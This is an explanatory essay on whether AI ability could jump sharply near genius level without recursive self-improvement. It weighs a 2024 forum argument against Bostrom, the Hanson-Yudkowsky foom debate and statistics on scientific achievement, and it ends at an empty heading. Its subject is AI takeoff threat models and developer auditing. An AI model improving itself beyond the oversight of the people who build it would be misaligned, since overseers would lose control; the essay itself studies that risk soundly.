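# Could AI Ability Jump Near Genius Level Without Self-Improvement?

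## The argument that AI ability could jump without self-improvement

"Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI far beyond humans, which might take anywhere from days to decades. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which in turn make better ones. The idea dates from 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how I. J. Good observed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design increasingly superior systems, and called the outcome an intelligence explosion.

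A less familiar argument does not depend on self-improvement. On this view, near the level of the best human thinkers, a small gain in ability, or in the inputs that produce it, could greatly increase what a system can accomplish. Suppose a company trains a model that reasons about as well as a strong physics professor. Its next model is slightly better and settles questions that had defeated the whole field, although neither model helped design itself. If that can happen, people who watch only for AI systems that redesign themselves could miss the start of a fast takeoff.

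The argument took its current form on 6 May 2024, when the pseudonymous Towards Keeperhood published *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. The post uses some machine learning terms.

### Compute, loss, scaling laws and hyperparameters

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Programmers have also found better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of calculation. "Effective compute", which includes these gains, has grown about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5 a year, larger spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to a little over 11.

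A language model learns by predicting text piece by piece, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some test of ability, to compute, data or model size. The usual shape is a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute, and A and α are fitted constants. If α is 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the loss by a little over 3 per cent. How many more problems the model can then solve is a separate question, and Genewein and colleagues name the step from scale to capability as the main uncertainty about further scaling.

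Hyperparameters are the settings a designer fixes before learning starts, such as the size of a network or its learning rate (how much each example changes the network). By analogy, people in this debate call the inherited features that govern how well a brain learns its hyperparameters.

### Two premises and a conclusion

Towards Keeperhood starts from the premise that, around Einstein's level, fairly small differences in ability lead to large differences in accomplishment (what a mind produces, as distinct from how well it reasons). On this account, Einstein was a bit better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, which was enough for him to produce several of the century's major results in 1905 alone.

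The other premise is that, in at least some designs, small changes in the inputs produce large changes in ability. The evidence is again Einstein, whose brain "didn't need to be trained on 3x the compute" of an ordinary physics professor's but became much better at forming deep understanding. Together, the premises imply that an AI near that level could go from useful to extraordinary after a modest change in its design or training. The author adds that forecasts that predict ability from compute growth will probably work badly, since they ignore the gap between Einstein and the average person.

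*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* sharpens the second premise with a statistical comparison. It treats each brain as a random draw of hyperparameters, with a great professor 5.4 standard deviations above the mean and Einstein 6.4. Doubling the training compute seems a much bigger change than the difference between those two draws. Yet the paper says it is far from obvious that doubling the compute of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would turn a great professor into an Einstein. The difference between the draws is small only in some respects, since on a bell curve about one person in 30 million reaches 5.4 and one in 13 billion reaches 6.4. Evolution finds good settings by drawing a great many brains, so it would seldom produce the higher one. An engineer who knew which setting to change might get there quickly, but nobody has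 shown that such a setting exists.

There are two possible explanations for the steepness. One is a "grokking cascade" around genius level, where a learner starts to pick up and improve capabilities quickly. (Grokking is a network's delayed switch from memorising its training examples to solving new ones.) The other is that brains gain more than transformers do from the same increase in inputs. Towards Keeperhood does not choose between them. The choice matters because a grokking cascade could happen in any learner that reaches the right level, including a scaled-up current model. If brains scale faster, the danger comes from a new architecture that nobody has yet built, and today's systems might never show the effect.

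The author is more cautious in the footnotes than in the title. One footnote grants that self-improvement is plausibly the more important factor in a takeoff, and likely so for AIs significantly smarter than Einstein. In another, the author considers whether a small advantage let Einstein make himself smarter repeatedly, in shrinking steps, but rejects this as the main cause of his success. A third discusses the possibility that evolution gave most people restraints on traits such as extreme reflectiveness, because very reflective ancestors had fewer children. If so, Einstein may have had unusually few restraints on a design that was always capable of his work, and his example would tell us little about how much tuning can improve an unrestrained system. The author replies that Einstein still stood far above runners-up who must also have had few restraints. This reply defends the premise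 about accomplishment better than the premise about inputs.

Towards Keeperhood would prefer that researchers stop advancing AI capabilities altogether but, failing that, recommends that developers monitor how quickly performance improves in training and stop to audit the model when it improves unusually fast. After a clean audit, they can scale up slowly and keep checking. If warning signs appear, they should halt and coordinate with governments and other laboratories. They should also take special care with new architectures and training methods.

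### Inputs, ability and accomplishment

The premises describe how inputs (compute, data, size, design settings) produce ability, and how ability produces accomplishment. A jump can arise at either step. Self-improvement adds a third step, from accomplishment back to inputs, when a system makes discoveries about AI that are used to build the next system.

Elasticities show how the links combine. If accomplishment has an elasticity of 3 with respect to ability, a 1 per cent rise in ability brings a rise of about 3 per cent in accomplishment. Write m for the elasticity of ability with respect to inputs and n for that of accomplishment with respect to ability. Then

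accomplishment ∝ ability^n and ability ∝ inputs^m, so accomplishment ∝ inputs^(m × n).

With moderate values of m = 2 and n = 3, a 10 per cent increase in inputs raises ability by 21 per cent and accomplishment by 77 per cent, and doubling inputs multiplies accomplishment by 64. But a shallow link can offset a steep one. With m = 0.1 and n = 6, doubling inputs raises ability by 7 per cent and accomplishment by about 50 per cent, which is a large gain but hardly a jump. The argument therefore needs both premises, or one link steep enough to make up for the other.

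The backward link can be added to the same arithmetic by letting p be the elasticity of inputs with respect to accomplishment. Each trip round the loop then multiplies a small initial gain by k = m × n × p. If k is below 1, the successive gains shrink, and an initial gain of size s adds up to s/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. When m × n is 6, feedback that turns a 6 per cent rise in accomplishment into a 1 per cent rise in inputs is enough for a runaway. The 2024 argument and the older one about self-improvement therefore conflict less than they seem to, because steep forward links allow even weak feedback to cause a runaway.

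Ability has no natural unit, so what "slightly smarter" means depends partly on the scale. If we replace any scale of ability with its square, m doubles and n halves, but their product stays the same. The choice of scale partly determines whether Einstein was "a bit" or "vastly" better than his colleagues, but it doesn't affect the observation that similar brains produced very different bodies of work. A commenter under *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* similarly objected that "intelligence" becomes ambiguous when separated from quality of insight, and proposed talking about how much optimisation it takes to get a system with greater insight.

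Constant elasticities also give the same proportional return at every level, so a claim that something distinctive happens around Einstein's level requires at least one link to grow steeper there. That would be a threshold effect, meaning a large change in outcome when a smoothly changing quantity passes some value. Comparing Einstein with other top physicists measures the slope only near the top. Showing that it is steeper there would also require measuring it at lower levels.

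The advice also has a gap, because an auditor who watches performance during training sees only the link in the chain from inputs to ability. If ability rises at its usual pace but accomplishment jumps, the training curves could look normal and the trigger would never fire. Developers would need to test frequently what a model can accomplish on hard open problems.

Readers of the 2024 post objected to both steps of its argument. One argued that Einstein got ahead because he was somewhat more insightful than anyone else alive, and that making a discovery first reveals almost nothing about absolute ability. Another asked why there had been no later Einsteins if a small edge is enough; perhaps earlier physicists had made the easier discoveries, and the ability required has since risen. A third reader raised the strongest objection to the premise about inputs. Human brains evolved under little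 selection pressure for abstract physics, so small changes to them could still yield large improvements. AI developers constantly tune their systems for abstract reasoning and have probably found most such gains already. If so, small changes can produce large differences in ability among people but not among AI systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known formula for the speed of a takeoff:

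rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, describes the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a "crossover" point, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence and a feedback loop begins. A jump without self-improvement comes instead from a fall in recalcitrance. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth, the same human effort improves the system ten times as fast. Bostrom suggests this might happen if researchers find one last missing insight when everything else is ready, if a system becomes able to read and absorbs the internet, or if its owners buy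 far more hardware.

According to the guide, Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is weak. A project would probably use cheap hardware and readable text on its way up to human level, so little of either would be left to exploit by the time it mattered. A commenter answered that systems below some level might be unable to use such resources at all, but conceded that someone must then explain why the ability to use them arrives suddenly. The guide also gives an example of how weak ordinary feedback is. If Google made its search product 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its work time, so k in the notation above is about 0.005.

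Bostrom's formula has no term for what intelligence accomplishes, so a jump in what an AI can accomplish with its intelligence would leave both sides of the equation unchanged.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

The distinction between sudden jumps in AI ability and self-improvement loops predates the 2024 post. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". The debate became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, Yudkowsky lists several sources of discontinuity, four of which are relevant to this argument.

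Cascades, cycles and insights do not require a mind to change its own workings. A cascade is a series of different developments, each leading to the next. For example, farming led to repeatable trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Even if the search for improvements proceeds at a constant rate, the result can look like a leap because each discovery happens to open the way to the next. A cycle is a highly regular cascade in which a process's output feeds directly back in as its input, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

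Yudkowsky arranges the causes of human achievement on five levels, from top to bottom: evolution, which wired the brain; the brain's own algorithms; skills of inquiry, such as the scientific method; ordinary knowledge; and particular problems, such as building a bridge. A change near the top affects every level below it. People have plenty of experience with the lower levels but almost none with redesigning their neural circuitry.

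The ability to improve itself does not guarantee that a system will keep improving, as two examples in Hanson and Yudkowsky show. An optimising compiler translates programs into faster machine code, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster (s = 0.2), and the extra speed lets it find more savings, with each gain a fifth of the one before (k = 0.2). The total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and levels off at s/(1 − k), or 25 per cent. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before, but then its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

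Hanson accepted the idea of insights but disputed their likely size. He replied that insights "vary enormously in how wide a scope of problems they assist", probably following something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope. His example was Douglas Engelbart's team, whose 1968 demonstration introduced the public to the computer mouse and hypertext. The team set out to build tools for building better tools, but never became radically productive even at that. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as the few key ones. If AI advances the same way, ability rises fairly smoothly with inputs, and a jump requires one of the rare large insights. The record so far favours Hanson on this point. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many accumulated incremental changes, and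 less to breakthroughs like the transformer. However, a power law still allows for an exceptionally large insight, and the 2024 argument requires only one.

Yudkowsky moved towards the view that AI ability could jump without self-improvement. In September 2021 he answered questions in a group chat, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, published the transcript. A participant asked how likely a hard takeoff was, and doubted that systems like GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, would lend themselves to very quick self-improvement. Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity was needed to produce systems that generalise, and by how fast those systems improved with more compute. He had once thought recursive self-improvement was necessary to get past human level, and had argued to Hanson that it would make fast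 gains possible. He could now imagine scaling a system past human level without it, and said that "you could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started", where "FOOM" means runaway self-improvement.

This supports only part of the 2024 claim, because Yudkowsky was describing systems that gain a lot from large amounts of compute and said nothing about ability rising especially steeply near genius level. He also drew the mildly reassuring inference that AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any intelligence explosion began. He still expected the self-improvement loop to take over once AI was well above human ability in all respects. One anonymous participant doubted even that, because current learning algorithms might already be close to optimal, which would leave a very capable AI only marginal improvements to find.

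### What counts as self-improvement

In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked a question that no one has fully resolved. Many innovations widen the range of things people can usefully change, so why reserve the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture? Yudkowsky replied that he was concerned with "the degree of reinvestable improvement", meaning improvement that goes into tools for making even better tools.

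*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-improvement" applied to everything from a model revising its draft to systems that conduct AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, define it strictly, as AI systems autonomously designing, building and training their successors. Fortune reported in June 2026 that they did not think AI had crossed that threshold. Genewein and colleagues use a broader definition, in which any reusable piece of data that saves later mental effort contributes to recursive improvement. They also include division of labour among agents if it frees resources for further growth.

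The definition of self-improvement can decide the argument before anyone considers the evidence. Under Anthropic's strict definition, all progress up to mid-2026 happened without self-improvement, so the 2024 claim is too easy to satisfy. Under the permissive definition, even Einstein consulting his notes counts as self-improvement, so the claim is nearly impossible to satisfy.

The defining test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement happens. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, express the same idea with an "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes. A fixed improver can produce better systems generation after generation, so better systems alone do not show that the ability to improve has grown. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver also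 changes. To judge a particular jump, we can also imagine that nothing the system produces reaches the design or training of any later version. If a jump of about the same size would still occur, it did not need self-improvement.

Longer thinking clearly doesn't require self-improvement. The model uses more inputs, in this case compute, and as Chen and colleagues note, the refined answer leaves no lasting change in the system once the task ends. The case is different if the developer trains the next version on the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way from its own searches, and its later gains depended on its earlier ones.

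Learning leaves a lasting change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies such changes as "persistent system adaptation", a category between revising an answer and altering the procedures that govern future updates. A physicist who learns a new branch of mathematics can solve more problems with much the same mind. Gaining knowledge in this way doesn't count as self-improvement, unless it is knowledge of how to build or train AI and somebody applies it.

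Better thinking habits are the hardest to classify. Testing a theory against extreme cases is a skill that helps with physics, but it may also help a thinker discover more good habits. That second effect forms a small loop, probably like the compiler's, with returns that soon fade. Some AI systems separate the two roles explicitly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes MetaSkill-Evolve, which updates its skills for particular tasks quickly and updates the higher-level skill that controls this process on a slower schedule. Only the updates to the higher-level skill count as recursive.

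Running more copies of a model adds inputs but doesn't make any copy more able. Together the copies may still accomplish far more, since millions of human-level researchers can outdo any one of them. Genewein and colleagues treat such collectives as a separate route to superintelligence. This gain counts as a jump without self-improvement as long as the copies work on something other than AI.

AI-assisted research, in which AI does part of the work of developing new AI, counts as the weak form of the self-improvement loop. This is true even when people direct every step, because the next model would arrive later or turn out worse without the help. The amount of help matters a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's growing share of research as proof that the process is sustained and feeds itself. But the share is now large. According to Chen and colleagues,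 Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged. A sudden gain at such a company could come from a steep forward link, from the AI's contribution to the research, or from both, and outsiders can see only the research the company chooses to publish.

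## What the record of great scientists shows

The premise that small differences in ability lead to large differences in accomplishment near Einstein's level rests mainly on the example of Einstein himself. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, by Towards Keeperhood, describes him as so far ahead of his time that most physicists rejected his theories for years because they could not understand them. One way to check this is to estimate how long other physicists would have taken to reach each of his main results without him.

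### Einstein's lead, result by result

Without Einstein, others would soon have reached two of his 1905 results. In May of that year, he explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, as the effect of molecules striking them. William Sutherland, working in Australia, published the same formula for how fast such particles spread that year, and Marian Smoluchowski published his own derivation in 1906.

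Special relativity was closer still. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published, with small errors, the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion. Henri Poincaré presented a corrected version on 5 June 1905, and the journal received Einstein's paper on 30 June, so Einstein had no lead in the mathematics. But he derived the equations from two simple postulates and dropped the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, which Lorentz and Poincaré both kept. His lead in this interpretation is harder to date, but it was probably not many years, since he later judged that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

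In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the spectrum of light that a hot body gives off, and derived it by assuming that matter exchanges energy in fixed portions. Einstein proposed in March 1905 that light itself comes in such portions, or quanta. He had noticed that the entropy of high-frequency light (roughly, its disorder) depends on its volume in exactly the same way as the entropy of a gas of separate particles. Towards Keeperhood writes that the idea explained the hot-body spectrum. This overstates the 1905 paper, because Einstein worked from an older formula that holds only at high frequencies.

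As the 2024 post recounts, Einstein suggested three experimental tests, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Robert Millikan's measurements confirmed Einstein's predictions, but in 1917 Millikan still insisted that the theory had no sound basis. Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize for the law of the photoelectric effect, but the citation did not mention light quanta. Most doubts lasted until 1923, when Arthur Compton found that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would.

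That 18-year delay measures how long other physicists took to accept the idea, not how long they would have taken to find it. If Compton's result would have led physicists to light quanta without Einstein, he was at most 18 years ahead. If someone else would have taken Planck's portions literally in 1910, Einstein was five years ahead. Towards Keeperhood takes its account from a book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and acknowledges in a footnote that the doubts of 1921 may have been weaker than Hofstadter suggests.

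Einstein worked on general relativity, his theory of gravity, from 1907 to November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, so he joined an eight-year effort for its last few months. Hilbert presented a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented his final equations, and popular accounts sometimes treat the race as a tie. But the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper differ from the version he published in 1916, and he may have added the final equations after seeing Einstein's. The other serious candidate for a new theory of gravity was Gunnar Nordström's theory of 1913, which predicted the wrong orbit for Mercury.

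Towards Keeperhood has since guessed that Einstein found general relativity about three times as fast as the rest of physics would have. Counting from 1907, other physicists would have found it in about 1931, 16 years after he did. Nobody can check that 16-year gap, though it is close to the upper estimate for light quanta.

Einstein's lead over other physicists ranged from nothing on one problem to perhaps a decade or two on another. It was small when several people were already working on the same problem with the same tools, and large when progress required giving up a view that experiments seemed to have settled. Because his lead depended so much on the problem, it is hard to estimate from a career like his a single rate at which accomplishment rises with ability.

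### Heavy tails without a threshold

Statistics on whole populations of scientists avoid some of the problems of relying on a single case. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists and the contributions of 1,325 physicists. He found that the number of people with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two and one with ten. This law implies that about 61 per cent of all authors (6/π²) publish only once, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

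Such a distribution has a heavy tail: extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Human traits such as height follow a bell curve closely, and test designers scale IQ scores to follow one. A threshold effect near the top would explain how a trait with a thin tail can lead to output with a heavy one, but there is a simpler explanation.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed it in 1957 after studying publication rates in research laboratories. Gwern, in *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with many steps, sets out the reasoning. A scientist has to think of an idea, do the background research, run experiments, write up the results, publish them and influence other scientists. Each step needs a different skill and works on the output of the step before, so the skills multiply. With eight factors,

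accomplishment = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₈.

Someone who is 10 per cent better than average on each of the eight factors produces about twice the average output, and someone who is 50 per cent better on each produces about 26 times the average (1.5⁸).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of accomplishment roughly follows one, and accomplishment itself follows what statisticians call a log-normal distribution. Most people cluster near the bottom and a few are very far out. If z is a person's position in standard deviations and σ is the spread of the logarithms, then

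accomplishment ∝ e^(σz).

Each extra standard deviation multiplies accomplishment by e^σ, whether the person starts at the average or at Einstein's level. The curve has no threshold, but it appears to have one because the absolute gains grow. For example, if an average person produced one unit and each standard deviation doubled output, the first would add one unit and the sixth would add 32.

Other processes give similar curves. Zener (1970) used Lotka's data to estimate the number of environmental factors behind success, and found that a Pareto distribution, which is a power law like Lotka's, fits the tail of incomes very well. Gwern warns that researchers often fit power laws without checking whether a log-normal fits better. Which curve fits better makes little difference to the argument about AI, since neither has a special point near the top.

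Shockley's model partly supports the premise about accomplishment, because it shows that small differences in skill can produce large differences in output if they occur at every step. A change that improves all eight factors by 10 per cent roughly doubles output, so the elasticity of accomplishment with respect to ability is 8, but improving only one factor by 10 per cent raises output by just 10 per cent. Whether a slightly better AI model would accomplish far more therefore depends on whether the improvement is general. A model that is very good at seven steps and very bad at the eighth would accomplish little more by improving further at the seven.

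### How much of a career is luck

Shockley's factors are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them one by one. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues estimated something close to their combined effect in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

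Their first finding was that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers that scientist publishes, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale made him retire. Scientists publish their best-known work fairly young mainly because they publish more papers in those years.

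The team then tried a model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write, with the impact of each paper drawn from one common distribution. It failed. Prolific scientists had bigger hits than the model predicted, and the biggest hits came from people whose other papers also did well. A second model fitted much better:

impact of a paper = Q × p,

where p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. On average, someone with a Q of about 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for one of them to reach 30 citations, while the best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 10 should reach 250. Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did.

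Sinatra and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.93 for the logarithm of luck and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q, their model's measure of a scientist's ability. Luck therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of the variation in the impact of a single paper. Over a long career the luck averages out while Q stays the same, so several great papers by one person are much better evidence of ability than one. On this model, Einstein's run of results is very unlikely to be due to chance.

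The logarithm of Q has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so each standard deviation multiplies Q by about 1.6. If that rate held all the way up, a scientist at +6.4 would have 19 times the Q of an average one, and a scientist at +5.4 would have 12 times. That gap is large in absolute terms, but the ratio is still only 1.6. A tenfold ratio would need a σ of 2.3, five times the value in the citation data. Even a slope that steep would not require a threshold, since a physicist at +3.4 would still produce a thousandth of what Einstein did.

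The sample behind these figures contains only people who stayed in physics for two decades, so a standard deviation among them is not a standard deviation among people in general. Sinatra and colleagues also could not find out where Q comes from, and it may reflect education, the employer or the size of the field as well as ability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, impact can have a heavy tail even when scientific ability does not.

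### Ability within the top 1 per cent

Q is calculated from the results of a career, so it can't show how ability leads to results. That requires measuring people's ability early and waiting to see what they achieve. The psychologist Julian Stanley began doing this in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he founded. Its staff gave the SAT, an American college entrance test, to children of 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3 per cent on ordinary school tests. The study has followed more than 5,000 people.

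*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) compared three groups at age 33 who had entered the study with scores in the top 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000. About 25 per cent of the first group, over 30 per cent of the second and over 50 per cent of the third had a doctorate (including degrees in law and medicine), compared with roughly 1 per cent of Americans. The groups grew up in slightly different years, so *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) also compared people within each of the first two groups, which contained 1,243 boys and 732 girls. The top quarter averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, higher incomes, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities.

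Better degrees explain only part of the difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* groups 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent by their highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

The results contradict a common belief that ability stops mattering above some level, often an IQ of 120. In a 2005 letter to *Science*, 79 academics wrote that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, reply that earlier studies missed the effect because their tests were too easy, their samples too small or their follow-up too short. Using data on more than 2,300 people, they again found no level above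 which more ability stopped helping.

A reader of Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* passes on the writer Erik Hoel's objection to the study. Hoel noted that 95 per cent of the participants in one such sample had taken some form of accelerated schooling, so the programme may have produced part of the success it recorded. That would inflate everyone's results, but it would distort comparisons between high and very high scorers only if the very high scorers benefited more from the acceleration. They may well have, since Lubinski and Benbow report that children in the top 1 in 10,000 could absorb at least twice as much in a three-week summer course as those in the top 1 in 200.

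For the claim about Einstein, the study rules out a plateau but gives no sign of a sudden rise. On a bell curve, the entry scores of the three groups are about 2.3, 2.6 and 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The share with doctorates doubled over that range, a real but gradual gain. High ability was also far from sufficient. Lubinski and Benbow report that, of the 320 people in a follow-up of the top 1 in 10,000, 15 per cent held a patent and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. One participant in the wider study won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31. Most of the others had successful careers without making any major discovery.

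### The arithmetic of the far tail

Towards Keeperhood's comparison, between a professor at +5.4 standard deviations and Einstein at +6.4, concerns people much rarer than any group in that study. For large z, the share of a bell curve that lies above z is close to

e^(−z²/2) / (z × √(2π)).

If ability is normally distributed, about 1 person in 30 million is more than 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 13 billion is more than 6.4 above it. The world had around 1.7 billion people in 1905, so it should have had about 57 people above +5.4, most of whom never studied or worked in physics. There was about a one in eight chance that anyone alive was above +6.4.

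On the same curve, the expected gap between the best person and the runner-up in a population of 1.7 billion is about 0.16 standard deviations, or between two and three IQ points. A lead of a full standard deviation would occur well under 1 per cent of the time. One commenter under the 2024 post used this point to argue that if the most intelligent person alive is probably only slightly ahead, and one such person far outdid the other leading physicists, then a small lead must make a large difference.

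The same commenter doubted that intelligence follows a bell curve so far out, and no test could show whether it does. To calibrate a test at +5.4 standard deviations, a publisher would need to test about 30 million people for each one expected to reach that level. The top group in the precocious-youth study was much less rare, at about 1 in 10,000, but even there some children of 12 or 13 got the highest possible score on a test for people four or five years older. By high school, most of the top 1 per cent scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

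IQ tests also miss some great scientists. Shockley and the physicist Luis Alvarez both won Nobel Prizes, but in the 1920s Lewis Terman had rejected them for his study of gifted children, the first large one, because they scored too low on a largely verbal IQ test.

The figure of +6.4 for Einstein is therefore a guess about how rare he was, based on his accomplishments, and not a measurement of his ability. Using it to show how much an extra standard deviation of ability adds to accomplishment is circular.

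### Priority, temperament and easier problems

Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the person who makes it first. Suppose one physicist would solve each of ten problems in nine and a half years, and a rival would need ten years for each. The faster physicist makes all ten discoveries and the rival makes none, yet each result arrives only six months sooner than it would have otherwise. The difference between the two is enormous when measured by discoveries, but 5 per cent when measured by time saved.

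This explanation fits Brownian motion and the mathematics of special relativity, where others were at most a year behind. It does not fit light quanta or general relativity, where no equal was close behind. Towards Keeperhood relies on such cases to claim that Einstein made key discoveries much faster than the rest of theoretical physics combined. The difference matters for AI forecasts because a system slightly better than every human could be first to solve many problems. That would look like a jump, although people might have solved most of them soon afterwards. A better measure would be how many years earlier each result came than it would have from people, which is hard to estimate even for the discoveries of 1905.

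Another objection is that Einstein's advantage was not mainly intelligence. A commenter under *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argued that Einstein had no more raw brainpower than many physicists but could envision theories that did not occur to others. The commenter also listed other traits that help with breakthroughs, including willingness to work on risky and unfashionable problems, doubt about established doctrine, and enough humility to drop ideas that fail. Planck is a good example because, as another reader observed, he came up with quantised energies first but did not take his own method seriously enough to see what he had found.

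Towards Keeperhood can answer that insight is part of ability, and in later writing uses a broad measure that includes good judgement and drive. That preserves the premise, but if ability includes everything that helps a scientist succeed, it is hardly surprising that people with slightly more of it succeed more, and it is no longer clear what "slightly" means. Shockley's model is more useful here. Einstein may have been merely excellent in reasoning, taste, persistence and independence, and the combination would still have been extraordinarily rare and productive. In that case, AI developers could not expect the same result from improving reasoning alone.

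The world has about five times as many people as in 1905, and far more of them study physics, yet no later Einstein has appeared. One reader attributed this to a shortage of easy discoveries. Another replied that the scarce ingredient may be temperament, which culture affects more than it affects intelligence, so many accessible discoveries could remain despite the large number of clever researchers.

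If Einstein's ability was 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, today's population should contain fewer than one such person on average, so the absence of a successor is unsurprising. If his lead was small, however, many people alive today should be about as able as he was, and the natural explanation is that the problems have become harder. In that case, an AI at Einstein's level might not achieve his kind of success. The AI results in mathematics from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence on this point than the history of physics.

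### A transition near +6 standard deviations?

In a later online discussion about raising human intelligence, Towards Keeperhood wrote that the differences in what people can do should widen sharply from about +6.3 standard deviations, on the broad measure that includes judgement and drive, because people at that level can teach themselves much better ways of thinking. Such a person might find a better way to describe what happens in their own mind, and practise until they can follow their thoughts with little effort. They could then see which steps led to a good idea and which were wasted, and train themselves accordingly. Eventually they would use this method to review the method itself.

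The other main participant, who writes as TsviBT, agreed that something like this happens but thought the effect was weaker, because people have one thread of attention and a skull of fixed size, reprogramming oneself is difficult, and the benefits are hard to share. TsviBT also saw no reason to expect an important transition at 6 standard deviations. Many abilities should have crude forerunners in less able people, so they would improve gradually. Others would have no forerunner and would appear suddenly, but these should be numerous and spread across enough levels that no single point stands out. Someone at +7.5 standard deviations would probably be smarter than anyone who has ever lived and could think some thoughts that no one has had before, but the same would have been true of a similar step at any other level.

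TsviBT thinks Einstein's level seems special because it is near the top of the human range, where nobody has already had the next thought. A third participant asked why a transition should fall exactly at the edge of the abilities people happen to have today. Towards Keeperhood conceded that the number was a rough estimate based on a handful of extraordinary people and might be wrong, then described a curve that gets steeper very quickly without a visible kink.

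The proposed mechanism also fits poorly with the 2024 argument, because it is a small self-improvement loop and the post was meant to describe gains that need no self-improvement. In the later discussion, the post's author still held that Einstein had not worked on optimising his own mind, so even if such a loop begins at +6.3, Einstein's career is not evidence for it.

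## What comparisons of brains show

The careers of great scientists are relevant to how ability leads to accomplishment. The 2024 post's other premise, that small changes in inputs can greatly change ability, is partly a claim about biology. The most dramatic biological example is the difference between people and chimpanzees, whose lineages separated some six or seven million years ago.

### A larger brain of the same kind

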